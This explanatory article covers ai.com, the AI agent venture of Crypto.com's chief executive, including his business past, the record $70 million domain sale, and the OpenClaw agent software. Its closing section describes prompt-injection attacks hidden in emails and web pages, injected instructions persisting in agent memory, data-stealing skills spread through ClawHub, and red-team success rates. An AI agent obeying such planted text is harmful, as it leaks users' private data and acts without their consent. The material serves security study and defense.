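# The launch of ai.com, the AI agent venture of Crypto.com's chief executive

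## Kris Marszalek, Crypto.com and the idea of a personal AI agent

ai.com is the artificial intelligence venture of Kris Marszalek, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com. Marszalek bought the web address in April 2025 for a reported $70 million. On 6 February 2026 he announced personal AI agents there, and two days later he advertised them at the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, where the rush of visitors overwhelmed the site. People could reserve a username but had to queue for an agent. As of 30 September 2026 no public release of the agents had come to light, and the company was reportedly still building "in stealth mode".

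Marszalek had taken a similar approach with Crypto.com, which also took a short, obvious name from an earlier owner and then advertised it to tens of millions of people. ai.com made the comparison itself in its launch announcement, *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI* (2026), which said Marszalek would bring agents to the mainstream "in the same way he led mass consumer adoption of cryptocurrency". Crypto.com is a much better precedent in some years of its history than in others.

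### Marszalek before cryptocurrency

Marszalek comes from Poland and spent his early career in consumer electronics and online retail, according to a profile by the crypto news site CryptoSlate. The broadcaster CNBC published the fullest account of those years in December 2022, an investigation available on Newsio as *Crypto.com CEO asks investors to overlook red flags from his business past* (2022). CNBC's reporters used court records, company filings and leaked databases of offshore firms.

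Marszalek's first large company was Starline, which he founded in 2004 and half owned. It made flash drives and hard drives for other brands, with an office in Hong Kong and a plant in mainland China. According to his LinkedIn page, he built it to 400 people and $81 million in sales within three years. In 2009 Starline agreed to a $5 million settlement with a client over faulty flash drives, and by the end of that year it was in bankruptcy proceedings, owing $2.2 million to Standard Chartered Bank. Marszalek had personally guaranteed the bank's loans, so he went bankrupt too. His representatives blamed customers who failed to repay credit during the financial crisis. But more than $1 million had gone from Starline to Marszalek during 2008 and 2009, and the judge wrote of an apparent "concerted effort to strip the cash" from the company. The court annulled the personal bankruptcy after a relative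 of Marszalek's business partner paid the debt.

By then he had moved on to BeeCrazy, a discount site modeled on Groupon. An Australian company, iBuy, bought it in October 2013 for $21 million in cash and stock and made Marszalek chief executive the following August. Under him, iBuy changed its name to Ensogo. The company lost more than $50 million in 2015 and shut down in June 2016, and Marszalek resigned the same day. Merchants who had sold goods in a last blowout sale said they were never paid, and one said she lost more than $25,000. Marszalek's representative acknowledged to CNBC that the shutdown had angered many people, and said Marszalek had opposed it.

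Crypto.com replied that there had been "never a finding of wrongdoing under Kris's leadership" at the earlier firms. That statement is in tension with the Starline judgment, in which the judge called one of Marszalek's explanations "inherently incredible". However, CNBC reported no evidence of wrongdoing at Crypto.com itself, and Marszalek has talked openly about the failures, calling them "battle scars". Two failed companies don't show whether a third or fourth will work, but they do explain why some journalists were wary of his later ventures.

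### From Monaco to Crypto.com

Foris Limited, the company behind what became Crypto.com, was founded in the month Ensogo closed. Its first product was Monaco, a cryptocurrency wallet and payment card. CNBC found that Monaco's leadership team consisted entirely of former Ensogo employees. In 2017 Monaco raised $25 million through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens, according to *How Crypto is betting huge on sports advertising* (2022), a Reuters report published by Inquirer.

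A year later it set out to buy a domain name, which is a website's address, such as crypto.com. The holder registers the name for a renewable term and can resell it. Registration is cheap. *Why are premium domains so expensive?* (Popa, 2026) puts the wholesale price of a .com name at $10.97 a year. Resale prices can be far higher, because each name is unique and other people registered the short, familiar words decades ago. After a resale, the name normally renews at the standard rate, so the buyer pays nearly all of the cost at the start. Popa explains that such a name is easy to say, type and remember, and makes a business look somewhat more established. It does not raise the site's position in Google's results. It is therefore worth most to a company that plans to show it to a very large audience.

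Matt Blaze, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies cryptography, the older meaning of "crypto", registered crypto.com in 1993 and turned down many offers for it. In January 2018 he was still telling reporters that it was not for sale, according to Finextra's *Cryptocurrency Visa card startup buys domain*. By July he had sold it to Monaco. Jackson (2018) reported his decision to sell in *Never Say Never! Crypto.com Owner Decides to Sell After All*, less than three months after writing about how tired Blaze was of unsolicited bids.

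Monaco did not disclose what it paid for the crypto.com domain. Tanaya Macheel, a reporter for the news network Cheddar, reported a price of $12 million, citing one person involved in the transaction. Domain sellers had guessed $5 million to $10 million. If the $12 million figure is right, the startup spent the equivalent of almost half of what it had raised in its coin offering on the domain. It then renamed itself Crypto.com.

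Crypto.com is a private company based in Singapore. It earns fees on customers' trades in digital currencies such as bitcoin and on debit cards it offers with Visa. It opened its exchange in 2019, seven years after its larger American rival Coinbase was founded, but by February 2022 the research firm CryptoCompare ranked it sixth in the world by daily trading volume.

Reuters reported in February 2022 that Crypto.com had "more than 10 million" users. The company's marketing chief, Steven Kalifowitz, told a conference later that year that users had grown from 10 million in early 2021 to 50 million by April 2022, according to the trade publication SportBusiness, so Reuters was probably using an old count. The ai.com announcement of February 2026 claimed that Crypto.com had over 150 million retail users. These are largely the company's own figures, and they may include people who opened an account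 but don't trade.

### The advertising, and the crash after it

In 2021 the company began spending heavily on advertising and sports sponsorship. In October it launched a $100 million campaign in 20 countries, built around a commercial starring the actor Matt Damon. In November it bought the naming rights to the Staples Center in Los Angeles, home of the Lakers basketball team, for a reported $700 million over 20 years, and the building became the Crypto.com Arena. SportBusiness also lists $150 million over five years for Formula 1 motor racing and $175 million over ten for the Ultimate Fighting Championship. The annual amounts are more modest (the arena comes to $35 million a year), but a sponsor has to keep paying them even in bad years.

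The company's first Super Bowl commercial followed on 13 February 2022. It starred the basketball player LeBron James, who met a computer-generated version of himself at 18 and gave him advice about calling his own shots, according to Payment Expert's *LeBron James stars in crypto.com debut Super Bowl commercial* (2022). Accounts of the period often confuse it with the Damon campaign, as CNBC's investigation did. The broadcaster, NBC, was charging up to $7 million for 30 seconds, for an audience of around 100 million. Several other crypto platforms, including the exchange FTX, bought time in the same game. Robert Siegel, a lecturer at Stanford's business school, described Crypto.com's strategy to Reuters: "we've got lots of cash. Let's get our name out there."

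Kalifowitz credited sponsorship with much of the fivefold growth in users. The company did grow fast, and the *Financial Times* put its 2021 revenue above $1.2 billion. But bitcoin rose from about $7,300 at the start of 2020 to more than $68,000 in November 2021, and a rise like that attracts customers even without advertising. Coinbase had 72 million users by early 2022, though Roberts (2022), in *Crypto.com's name is all over the 2022 World Cup*, considered its large marketing spending modest compared with Crypto.com's. Advertising so widely during a boom probably helped Crypto.com, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

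Then prices fell, and in 2022 Crypto.com announced 260 job cuts, about 5% of its staff. By October the trade magazine *Ad Age* had reported that the true number exceeded 2,000, or 30% to 40% of the workforce, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. Crypto.com also backed out of a deal to sponsor European football's Champions League, which Knight (2022) covered in *Crypto.com reportedly pulling out of $495 million sponsorship deal*. It withdrew during talks, before either side had signed a contract, according to The Block's *Crypto.com pulls out of Uefa Champions League deal at 11th hour* (2022).

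The worst period came in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and its customers lost access to billions of dollars. Crypto.com's own token, CRO, fell almost 45% in a week. *Crypto.com CEO says its exposure to FTX was limited to $10 million* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that Marszalek said on a livestream that the company would stay in business, and put its exposure to FTX at $10 million. It did not help that Crypto.com had mistakenly sent about $400 million in ether, a cryptocurrency, to another exchange the month before, and had admitted it only after outsiders spotted the transfer in public records. The company said it got the funds back. By December, all CRO tokens were together worth a little over $1.6 billion, down from more than $22 billion a year earlier.

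In December Crypto.com published a study in which the accounting firm Mazars said the company held enough assets to cover every customer deposit. CNBC called the study an audit, but Roberts wrote that it was not a serious one and asked how the company was paying for its sponsorships. He allowed that Crypto.com might be fine, but wrote that FTX and other heavy advertisers "were fine until they weren't", and thought it was up to Crypto.com to prove that it was not following them.

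Crypto.com survived despite the pessimists' predictions, kept its arena and went on adding users. That made it a mixed precedent for Marszalek's ai.com. A bought name and heavy advertising helped build a lasting business, but Crypto.com already had a working product when the advertisements ran, and it still had to cut staff heavily when the boom ended. The timing in 2026 was also odd. Engadget's *The Crypto.com guy bought AI.com (and a Super Bowl ad)* compared the excitement around AI to the crypto mood of late 2021, and noted that crypto was in another slump, with bitcoin under $66,000 after a high of $127,000 the previous October.

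### What a personal AI agent does

The product that Marszalek advertised in 2026 is built on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text. A chatbot lets people use such a model through a chat window. If someone asks a chatbot for help moving a dentist's appointment, it drafts an email. The person then copies the draft into a mail program, fills in a suitable date, and sends it.

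An AI agent is software in which a language model takes actions to carry out a user's task, such as sending an email. The model itself only produces text, but the program around it lets it request operations such as searching a mailbox, reading a calendar or sending a message. When the model's output contains a request, the program performs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request, until the task is done. To move a dentist appointment, an agent might find the clinic's last email, look up free afternoons, write and send a message, and change the calendar entry once the clinic replies.

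The agent needs access to the user's accounts, which a chatbot that only drafts text does not. Unless it stops to ask for approval, nobody reads its messages before they go out. A user can correct a wrong date in a chatbot's draft, but an agent would already have sent it to the clinic. In stock trading, which ai.com listed among the coming uses of its agents, such a mistake costs money. Asking for approval at every step would catch more errors, but it would also hand back to the user much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

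ai.com also attached a much larger aim to its agents. Its stated mission is to speed the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and some ask for a good deal more than others. Marszalek's reasoning was that a very large number of agents, each improving itself and passing the improvements to the rest, would bring AGI closer. A personal assistant needs nothing of the kind in order to be useful: it can book a dentist while falling far short of any definition of AGI.

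The basic idea was not new. Engadget noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already promising agents, and that Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork had persuaded some people that AI might make them more productive. Marszalek proposed to make setup easier, so that someone with no technical knowledge could create an agent in a minute. Engadget found the offer "notably lacking in hard details" and could not tell whether ai.com had its own language models or would license another company's.

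## The ai.com domain and its $70 million price

Even without details of the product, ai.com drew attention for its domain name. Marszalek is the fourth known owner of the name, which had little to do with artificial intelligence for most of its history.

### The owners before Marszalek

The fullest history of the name is a post by MattTheOne on the domain traders' forum NamePros. According to the post, the domain was registered on 4 May 1993 and first held by Advanced Instruments Corporation, an American company. The post is a weak source because NamePros has closed the member's account and the archived web pages behind the claim about the first holder go back only to 1996. An article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, *Domain aicom redirects to Deepseek official website instead of ChatGPT*, also gives 1993 as the year of registration, with the registration paid up until May 2031.

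In the early 2000s the name passed to Future Media Architects, a Kuwaiti-owned company that held more than 120,000 domains as investments. It kept ai.com until September 2021. Elliot Silver, a domain investor who runs a news site about the trade, then learned from an automatic alert that the name had moved to a different registrar, a company that manages domain registrations. He asked Jeff Gabriel, whose brokerage Saw.com had been offering the name, and Gabriel confirmed that Future Media Architects had sold it. Gabriel posted his own notice, *AI.com Has Sold* (Gabriel, 2021), on 30 September.

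Neither side announced the price of the sale, which took place more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Silver, in *AI.com Sold via Saw.com*, understood that the asking price was $11 million, and many later accounts, including MattTheOne's, reported that as the price paid. Gabriel would describe the buyer only as "someone in the NFT space", meaning the trade in digital tokens that record ownership of things like pictures.

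The buyer was almost certainly Arsyan Ismail, a Malaysian crypto investor. His name became public only in 2026, as the seller of ai.com to Marszalek. However, the trade site Domain Name Wire (2026) treats the Saw.com deal as his purchase, and The Standard reported that the registration was based in Kuala Lumpur. Ismail said he bought the domain because A.I. are his initials.

After Marszalek's announcement, a false story spread around the world that Ismail had bought the name in 1993, aged ten, for $100 on his mother's credit card. Domain Name Wire pointed out that the press had covered the 2021 sale widely at the time. MattTheOne added that registration was free in 1993 and that Malaysia had no commercial internet access until 1995. The story persisted. When Marszalek appeared on the technology talk show TBPN in February 2026, one of the hosts mentioned hearing that the owner "sat on it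 for thirty years", and Marszalek did not correct this.

### Where the address led, 2023 to 2025

Ismail redirected ai.com to somebody else's website and built nothing on it himself. A redirect is an instruction to the visitor's browser to load a different page. It costs next to nothing, and the owner of the destination doesn't have to agree to it or know about it.

MattTheOne dates ai.com's first redirect to ChatGPT to February 2023. Many people concluded that OpenAI had bought the domain, perhaps for Saw.com's $11 million asking price. At the start of August, it began redirecting to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company, and the same people wondered whether Musk had bought it. The technology site gHacks' *AI.com domain now redirects to Musk's xAI* (2023) reached the sounder conclusion that the owner was anonymous and that OpenAI may never have owned the domain.

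In February 2024 the address led to a video about AI-generated clips by the YouTuber Marques Brownlee, who said he did not own the domain either, according to The American Bazaar. By March it led to Google's Gemini chatbot, and in January 2025 to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model was then dominating the news. The Standard, however, reported that ai.com had pointed to ChatGPT "since 2024", which is either a mistake or refers to a switch back to ChatGPT that nobody else recorded.

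MattTheOne thinks the redirects were a deliberate way to get free publicity and raise the price. That is plausible, since each switch produced a round of articles about who owned ai.com, and the last switch came about a month before the name went on sale. The switches also show that a redirect is weak evidence of who owns a domain.

### The sale in April 2025

Ismail's broker was Larry Fischer of GetYourDomain.com, who had sold Messenger.com to Facebook and Teams.com to Microsoft. In early March 2025 Fischer gave the story to the technology publication The Information. The headline put the asking price at $100 million, and Fischer said he thought the name could fetch more. Jackson reported on 3 March, in *AI.com Broker Larry Fischer and the Domain's Owner Comment*, that there had already been offers above the existing record of $30 million. Fischer called the name "a trophy piece" and suggested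 Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk as the sort of people who might want it.

So the $100 million was the price a salesman hoped to get, though some later coverage treated it as a valuation. Engadget, for example, described the name as "valued at one point at $100 million". No appraiser or bidder is on record as valuing the domain at that amount, and the reported sale price was 30% lower.

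Marszalek said on TBPN that he had just bought another domain when the agent on that purchase mentioned that ai.com was for sale. He got on the phone the same day and shook hands on a deal, but there was a serious rival bidder, and he had to speak to the owner himself on the day of closing to complete the purchase. His agent was probably John Mauriello of DomainAssets.com. Jackson reported in *AI.com Sold for $70 Million in Biggest Domain Name Sale Ever Recorded* that Mauriello represented the buyer and had also helped Marszalek acquire XBT.com.

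Marszalek also claimed that the losing side offered him more than $500 million for the name right after closing, and that he could have pushed the offer to $1 billion. The claim is uncorroborated and hard to reconcile with the auction, because a bidder who thought the name was worth $500 million could have outbid him for a small fraction of that. Somebody may have made a large offer, but the figure should not count as evidence of what ai.com is worth.

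### What became public in February 2026

People in the domain trade knew by the spring of 2025 that ai.com had sold, but the buyer and the price stayed secret for about ten months. The *Financial Times* published both as an exclusive on 6 February 2026. In an X post that day, reproduced by the crypto news site ForkLog, Marszalek wrote that he had purchased the name "in April". Fischer gave the $70 million figure on LinkedIn, according to Silver's *AI.com Acquired by Crypto.com Founder for $70 Million*. Three days later Fischer's firm issued a press release, *GetYourDomain.com Brokers the $70 Million Sale of AI.com* (2026), which named Ismail as the seller.

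The buyer and the month come from Marszalek's own statements, and Jackson independently dates the closing to April 2025. The price comes mainly from Fischer. According to Gizmodo, the *Financial Times* also attributed it to the deal's broker, so the many articles that repeat $70 million are not separate confirmations. Marszalek did not dispute the number when the TBPN hosts put it to him, which is some evidence for it. But no public company was involved, so there is no audited filing to check it against. Fischer earns his living from high domain prices and had a motive to publicize this one, but he would have risked his reputation by inventing it.

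The *Financial Times* reported that the payment was made in cryptocurrency, a detail repeated in Kirui's *$70M for AI.com Domain* (2026) and TechRadar's *Biggest ever website domain deal sees AI.com bought by Crypto.com founder*. Fischer's press release leaves it out. Domain Name Wire also reported it, and said that Ismail had originally bought the name with cryptocurrency, so his return "wasn't quite what it seems". If he paid the full $11 million asking price in bitcoin and received bitcoin in 2025, he would have multiplied his money more than sixfold in dollars but only about threefold in bitcoin, because bitcoin's price had roughly doubled. The actual currencies and the 2021 price are unknown.

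Several reports date the sale to 2026. TechRadar wrote that Marszalek acquired the name "right ahead of the 2026 Super Bowl", and a table in Strategic Revenue's *AI.com and the $70 Million Domain Name Sale That Redefines the Market* gives 2026 as the year of the final price. The error comes partly from how the domain trade records sales. Jackson added ai.com to his chart of 2026 sales because the price became public that year, although he knew the deal had closed in April 2025. The earlier date matters for judging what came later, because it gave Marszalek about ten months to prepare a product rather than the few days he would have had after a February 2026 purchase.

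### Why anyone pays this much

Buyers pay first of all for scarcity. Only 676 .com names consist of two letters, and only ai.com uses the common abbreviation for artificial intelligence. A company that wants the name has to negotiate with its owner, who can wait for a higher offer.

Short names also bring visitors without the per-click charge of search advertising, because some people type a likely address straight into the browser to see what is there. Ismail's redirects suggest that ai.com had a fair number of such visitors, since people kept noticing where it led. At six characters, ai.com also suits television advertising, where viewers have a few seconds to take in the address.

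Trust matters more than usual for an agent that wants access to people's email. A familiar address may help, but it wasn't enough to reassure two TBPN hosts, both technology journalists. One went to ai.com after the commercial, was asked to log in with his Google account, thought about everything in his Gmail and stopped there. The other planned to sign up with a dummy account. Two people are too few to show how the wider public reacted.

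The best argument for the price is that the domain can be resold if the product fails, while money spent on advertising is gone. Marszalek had also seen the strategy of buying an expensive domain work once, with Crypto.com. On TBPN, he confirmed that domain's reported $12 million price, said it was about a third of the company's capital at the time, and called it a harder decision than buying ai.com.

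Most people, however, find an AI service through an app, a link from a friend or a search engine rather than by guessing its address, and an expensive name gives no advantage there, as Popa noted. ChatGPT became famous with an awkward name and no premium domain. Trademark law also gives little protection to words that merely describe a product, so owning ai.com doesn't allow Marszalek to stop every rival from calling its product AI.

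The domain's resale value is also uncertain. Very few people can pay tens of millions of dollars for a web address, and the owner may have to wait years for one of them to want it. Until then, it has no market price. Demand for AI names can also fall quickly. CircleID's *.com Domain Sales Reach Record $93.3 Million as .ai Volume Falls 82%* covers third-quarter 2026 figures from Escrow.com, a service that holds the buyer's money until a domain changes hands. Names ending in .ai, the code of the Caribbean territory of Anguilla and a favorite of AI startups, lost most of their volume in the same quarter that .com names set a record. These figures are mixed news for ai.com, which is a .com name about AI. Marszalek's $70 million purchase equals three quarters of that record .com total.

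If ai.com charged $20 a month, a price assumed purely for illustration, each subscriber would bring in $240 a year, and about 292,000 people would have to pay for a full year to cover the $70 million price of the domain. That is before any costs, and agents are expensive to run because every step of a task uses a language model. If half of each subscription went on computing, the number would double to about 583,000. But a domain does not wear out, and Marszalek told TBPN that he was thinking about what he could do with it in ten years. Over ten years, about 29,000 subscribers at a time would cover the price, ignoring interest and running costs.

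That target is not absurd for a company with a popular product, but without a product the name earns nothing. Strategic Revenue similarly argued that what Marszalek builds will decide whether the purchase was far-sighted or an example of "peak-market enthusiasm". At the $8 million that the TBPN hosts mentioned for the Super Bowl spot, the $70 million would also have paid for almost nine such spots.

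### Voice.com and Chat.com

Voice.com held the record for a domain sale price before ai.com. The software company MicroStrategy sold it in 2019 for $30 million to Block.one, a blockchain company that wanted it for a new social network called Voice. The network opened to the public in 2020, became an NFT marketplace in 2021, and shut down in 2023. Its short, plain name did not attract enough users to keep it running.

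Chat.com went better, at least for Dharmesh Shah, a co-founder of the software company HubSpot. He bought it in 2023 for $15.5 million, in a sale that Fischer also brokered. Shah said at the time that he would not use it for his own company and would sell if a buyer appeared. He sold it within months and gave $250,000 of the gains to the education charity Khan Academy, according to Fortune (2024). The buyer stayed secret until November 2024, when Altman posted only the address on X and Shah confirmed that OpenAI had bought it. PC Gamer reported that Shah has said he got more than he paid, but not how much more.

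OpenAI set chat.com to forward visitors to chatgpt.com, where the product already was, and did not rename anything. Chat.com is therefore a useful second address for a product that was already popular, and weak evidence that a domain can build a business from nothing. As with ai.com, there is confusion over when the domain was bought. ForkLog, for example, reports that OpenAI bought it at the end of 2024 for $15.5 million, which combines the date of the disclosure with the price that Shah paid.

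Marszalek's position in 2025 was closer to Block.one's than to OpenAI's, because he bought the name first and then had to find a product for it. His advantage over Block.one was that the public was already looking for AI services, but many companies already offered them.

### Was it a record?

Fischer's firm called the deal "the largest domain name transaction ever completed". Lists of expensive domains include much higher prices for Cars.com and Business.com, but those buyers got a business along with the name. BetaKit's *Shopify buys shop.com domain* (2026) cites both as if they were ordinary domain sales. ForkLog also mentions CarInsurance.com, which was likewise sold with a business.

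| Name | Year | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars.com | 2014 | $872.3 million | A value that accountants gave the name within a company takeover |
| Business.com | 2007 | $345 million | A whole company |
| CarInsurance.com | 2010 | $49.7 million | A working website and its business |
| ai.com | 2025 | $70 million | The domain |
| Voice.com | 2019 | $30 million | The domain |
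| Chat.com | 2023 | $15.5 million | The domain |

It is fair to leave those businesses out, because the buyer of Cars.com acquired a company with staff, customers and revenue, and nobody offered $872.3 million for the domain alone. Without them, ai.com set the record among domain sales with public prices, at more than double the previous record.

A larger sale may have gone unreported, because private buyers and sellers often keep their prices secret, as Marszalek did for ten months. Instalment deals are also hard to rank. In 2005 the operator of Vegas.com agreed to buy LasVegas.com for $12 million up front and further payments until 2040. Those payments are about $2.5 million a year, according to a filing by the ticket company Vivid Seats, which now owns Vegas.com. The total could exceed $70 million, but the buyer can abandon the purchase at any time, so it is reasonable to exclude payments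 it may never make.

The record set by ai.com's price has probably been broken. On 28 September 2026 the American retailer Market America announced that it had sold Shop.com to Shopify, the Canadian company whose software runs online stores. The announcement, reprinted by Hackney (2026) in *Shopify acquires the domain name Shop.com*, did not include a price. Andrew Rosener, a broker not involved in the deal, reported that Shopify had paid $100 million, but he had heard this indirectly. The name had sold for $3.5 million in 2003.

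Better evidence came on 3 November, when Shopify published its accounts for the quarter ending 30 September. They show that Shopify spent $99 million in cash on intangible assets, a category that includes domain names, compared with nothing in the same quarter of 2025. George Kirikos, a researcher who searches company filings for domain prices, linked the figure to Shop.com. However, CircleID's *Shopify Filing Points to $99 Million Price for Shop.com Domain Acquisition* points out that Shopify does not name Shop.com in the filing or say that the whole sum went on one purchase.

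The inference is still strong. The timing fits, the amount is almost exactly what Rosener had reported, and Shopify could have spent as much as $28 million of the total on other things and still paid at least as much for Shop.com as ai.com cost. The main doubt is whether the price was for the domain alone. Market America had moved its own store onto Shopify's software six days before it announced the sale, so the two companies may have negotiated the move and the sale together.

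Shopify did not answer BetaKit's question about the price. It said the address would give shoppers "an easier way to use Shop on the web", referring to its existing shopping service.

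## OpenClaw, the open-source agent ai.com said it was built on

In February 2026 Marszalek called ai.com a "secure implementation of OpenClaw", and the first anywhere that was also easy to use. OpenClaw is free software that turns a language model into a personal agent. One programmer had published the first version less than three months earlier. Marszalek also said that ai.com had removed the need for technical skills and strengthened the security.

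The wording comes from a blog post of 15 February by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2026) did not date the original statement, but in it Marszalek wrote that OpenClaw "went viral two weeks ago", which suggests he wrote it in the days around the Super Bowl. Willison thought ai.com looked like vaporware, a product that a company announces but does not have, because visitors could only reserve a handle (a username).

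Marszalek made a weaker claim on TBPN. He said his team began building the product in mid-2025 and that "it just didn't click" until Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.5 model that November. Then they saw OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, and started "adding some elements of their architecture". When the hosts asked whether ai.com was building on a copy of OpenClaw's code, he did not answer directly. An implementation of OpenClaw would inherit most of its strengths and flaws, while a product that borrows a few ideas might not. Either way, the OpenClaw part of ai.com was at most eleven weeks old when the commercial aired, and probably much younger, since few people had heard of the software before January.

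### From a weekend project to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the software on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for sending and receiving WhatsApp messages from the command line. He renamed it CLAWDIS on 3 December, first described it as a "Personal AI Assistant" on 19 December, and called it Clawdbot from 4 January. Willison later traced these names through the project's code history.

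The name was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider it. On 27 January he switched to Moltbot, which he and his users had picked in a 5 a.m. brainstorm because lobsters molt to grow. He found that it "never quite rolled off the tongue", and three days later he settled on OpenClaw. In his announcement on the OpenClaw blog, he wrote that the project had drawn two million visitors in one week and had over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

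By 15 February, OpenClaw had 196,000 stars, and 600 people had contributed code. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures measure curiosity better than use. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* does describe people using it to send emails, summarize their inboxes, manage their calendars and check in for flights, all from their usual chat apps. The license lets anyone build a product on the code, and the Chinese companies Tencent and Z.ai soon announced services of their own.

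On 14 February, six days after ai.com's commercial, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. SecurityWeek reported that OpenClaw would pass to an independent foundation, with financial and technical support from OpenAI. In a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), Steinberger wrote that his next mission was "to build an agent that even my mum can use". He thought that would take a much broader change, access to the latest models and "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". Marszalek had just told the public he had more or less this product, but Steinberger, who knew the software best, considered it unfinished.

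The project went on without Steinberger in charge. On 30 August 2026 it released version 2.0, to which 933 people had contributed, 569 of them for the first time. According to the OpenClaw blog, the release contained more than 16,000 code changes, about half of all those ever merged into the project. The team had set out to simplify installation, and new users could now connect a ChatGPT or Claude subscription they already had, skip most of the configuration, and finish setting up by talking to the agent in a browser. Ease of use had been half of Marszalek's pitch for ai.com in February, and by September the free OpenClaw had narrowed ai.com's advantage there.

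### From a message to a finished task

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a WhatsApp message asking it to move Thursday's dentist appointment to an afternoon next week. The message first goes to the gateway, a program that runs constantly in the background on the user's computer or a rented server. A single gateway handles all of the user's messaging accounts, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. The gateway can check whether the sender is on a list of permitted people, and it works out which conversation the message belongs to.

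The gateway then assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will read. The model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt has to include any information about the user that the agent needs. OpenClaw keeps this information in ordinary text files that the user can open and edit. According to OpenClaw's documentation, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona and limits, IDENTITY.md its name, USER.md a profile of the user, and AGENTS.md its operating instructions. *Core Concepts*, an independent guide to the software, also describes a file of long-term memories and a set of daily notes. The agent searches the notes when it needs them, and a nightly process copies lasting facts from them into long-term memory. In this example, USER.md might record that the user is free after two on Tuesdays.

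Next the gateway sends the prompt to a language model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The files are stored on the user's disk, but anything included in a prompt is sent to that company. People who chose OpenClaw for privacy could easily miss this.

The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool. OpenClaw has fairly few tools, but they are very general. When Willison asked his installation to list them in February, they included reading and writing files, running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. Running commands is the most powerful, because a command can do nearly anything the user could do on the same computer.

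Skills supply the knowledge about email or dentists that these tools lack. A skill is a package of instructions or code that gives the agent a new ability. It can be just a short text file, like one in *Core Concepts* with instructions for the model to search the web when someone asks about the weather and reply with the temperature and any alerts. A Gmail skill could include the command for searching a mailbox. Users write their own skills or download other people's from a public repository called ClawHub.

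The dentist example takes four calls to the model. The first output is a request to search the mailbox for the clinic's name. The gateway runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. With the clinic's last email now in the conversation, the model outputs a request for next week's calendar. The calendar shows that Tuesday at three is free, so the third output is a request for the gateway to email the clinic asking for that time. The fourth output tells the user that the agent has asked the clinic for Tuesday at three. The loop ends there because this output contains no further request.

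The appointment has not moved yet, because the clinic still has to reply. OpenClaw's biggest difference from a chatbot is that it can act without waiting for someone to type. A timer called the heartbeat starts a new turn every 30 minutes by default and tells the agent to check for anything that needs attention. If the user has the agent watch the inbox, one of these turns will find the clinic's confirmation. The agent then changes the calendar entry and messages the user. When nothing needs attention, the model returns a code that means "no reply", and the user gets no message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how the developers have since turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job that users can edit or delete, though the default is still 30 minutes.

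A check every half hour comes to 48 a day. Someone running one agent may hardly notice the bill, but a company hosting a million agents on that setting would pay for at least 48 million model calls a day, even if no customer asked for anything.

### Untrusted text, private data and the power to act

Even the harmless dentist request creates the conditions for a serious security problem. The agent reads an email that somebody else wrote, has access to the rest of the mailbox, and can send messages without asking. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) compares the software with a guideline called the Rule of Two, which says an agent should do no more than two of the following: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world. OpenClaw does all three by design. It would be safer if it gave one up, but it couldn't move the appointment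 without reading the clinic's email.

The best-known way to exploit the combination is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in a web page, email or file for instructions from its user. The model receives the user's request and the clinic's email as parts of one long text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. An attacker therefore only has to leave the text somewhere the agent will read it. OpenClaw marks outside content as untrusted, which helps, but a model can still follow instructions in the marked text. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) treats the exposure as structural, because the agent's normal work involves reading trusted and untrusted material together while having the power to act. If the agent saves an injected instruction to its memory, the instruction can also outlast the task, since the gateway will load it again later.

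An attacker who takes control of an agent can do many kinds of harm. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tests six agents of this type, running on several language models, on 205 cases in 13 categories. The categories include stealing credentials, copying out private data, and moving from one computer to others on the same network. The researchers wanted to see how far harm spreads once a model has tools, which they could not learn by testing whether a chatbot refuses bad requests.

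Estimates of how often prompt injection works vary enormously. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites an audit that examined the whole sequence of steps the agent took, in which OpenClaw scored only 57% for robustness to prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a much larger and more encouraging test from 2026, in which members of the public made 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios:

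| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

However, the organizers counted an attack as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. An agent that leaked a file and then told the user would have passed. The OpenClaw page also cites success rates above 80% for attackers who study a defense and adapt to it. The audit and the public test measured different things, so they do not really contradict each other. Newer models may well do better on both.

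Even the best figure in the table is worrying for a product meant for everyone. If it carried over to real use, an attacker who sent the same email to 100,000 agents would capture about 500 of them, and sending email is almost free. Steinberger called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem" when he announced the OpenClaw name. Solving it would have been a bigger achievement than building the agent, if that is what Marszalek meant by a "secure implementation".

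Attackers can exploit skills more easily, because a skill is a set of instructions that the user has asked the agent to follow, so the attacker doesn't need to hide them. In January 2026 researchers at the network company Cisco tested the top-ranked skill in the repository and found that it sent users' data to an outside server. Somebody had inflated the skill's popularity. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed in an experiment how easy it was to spread a malicious skill through ClawHub, according to Krebs on Security (2026). O'Reilly also found hundreds of OpenClaw servers that their owners had left exposed on the internet. An intruder could have read months of private messages on them and altered what the agent showed its owner.

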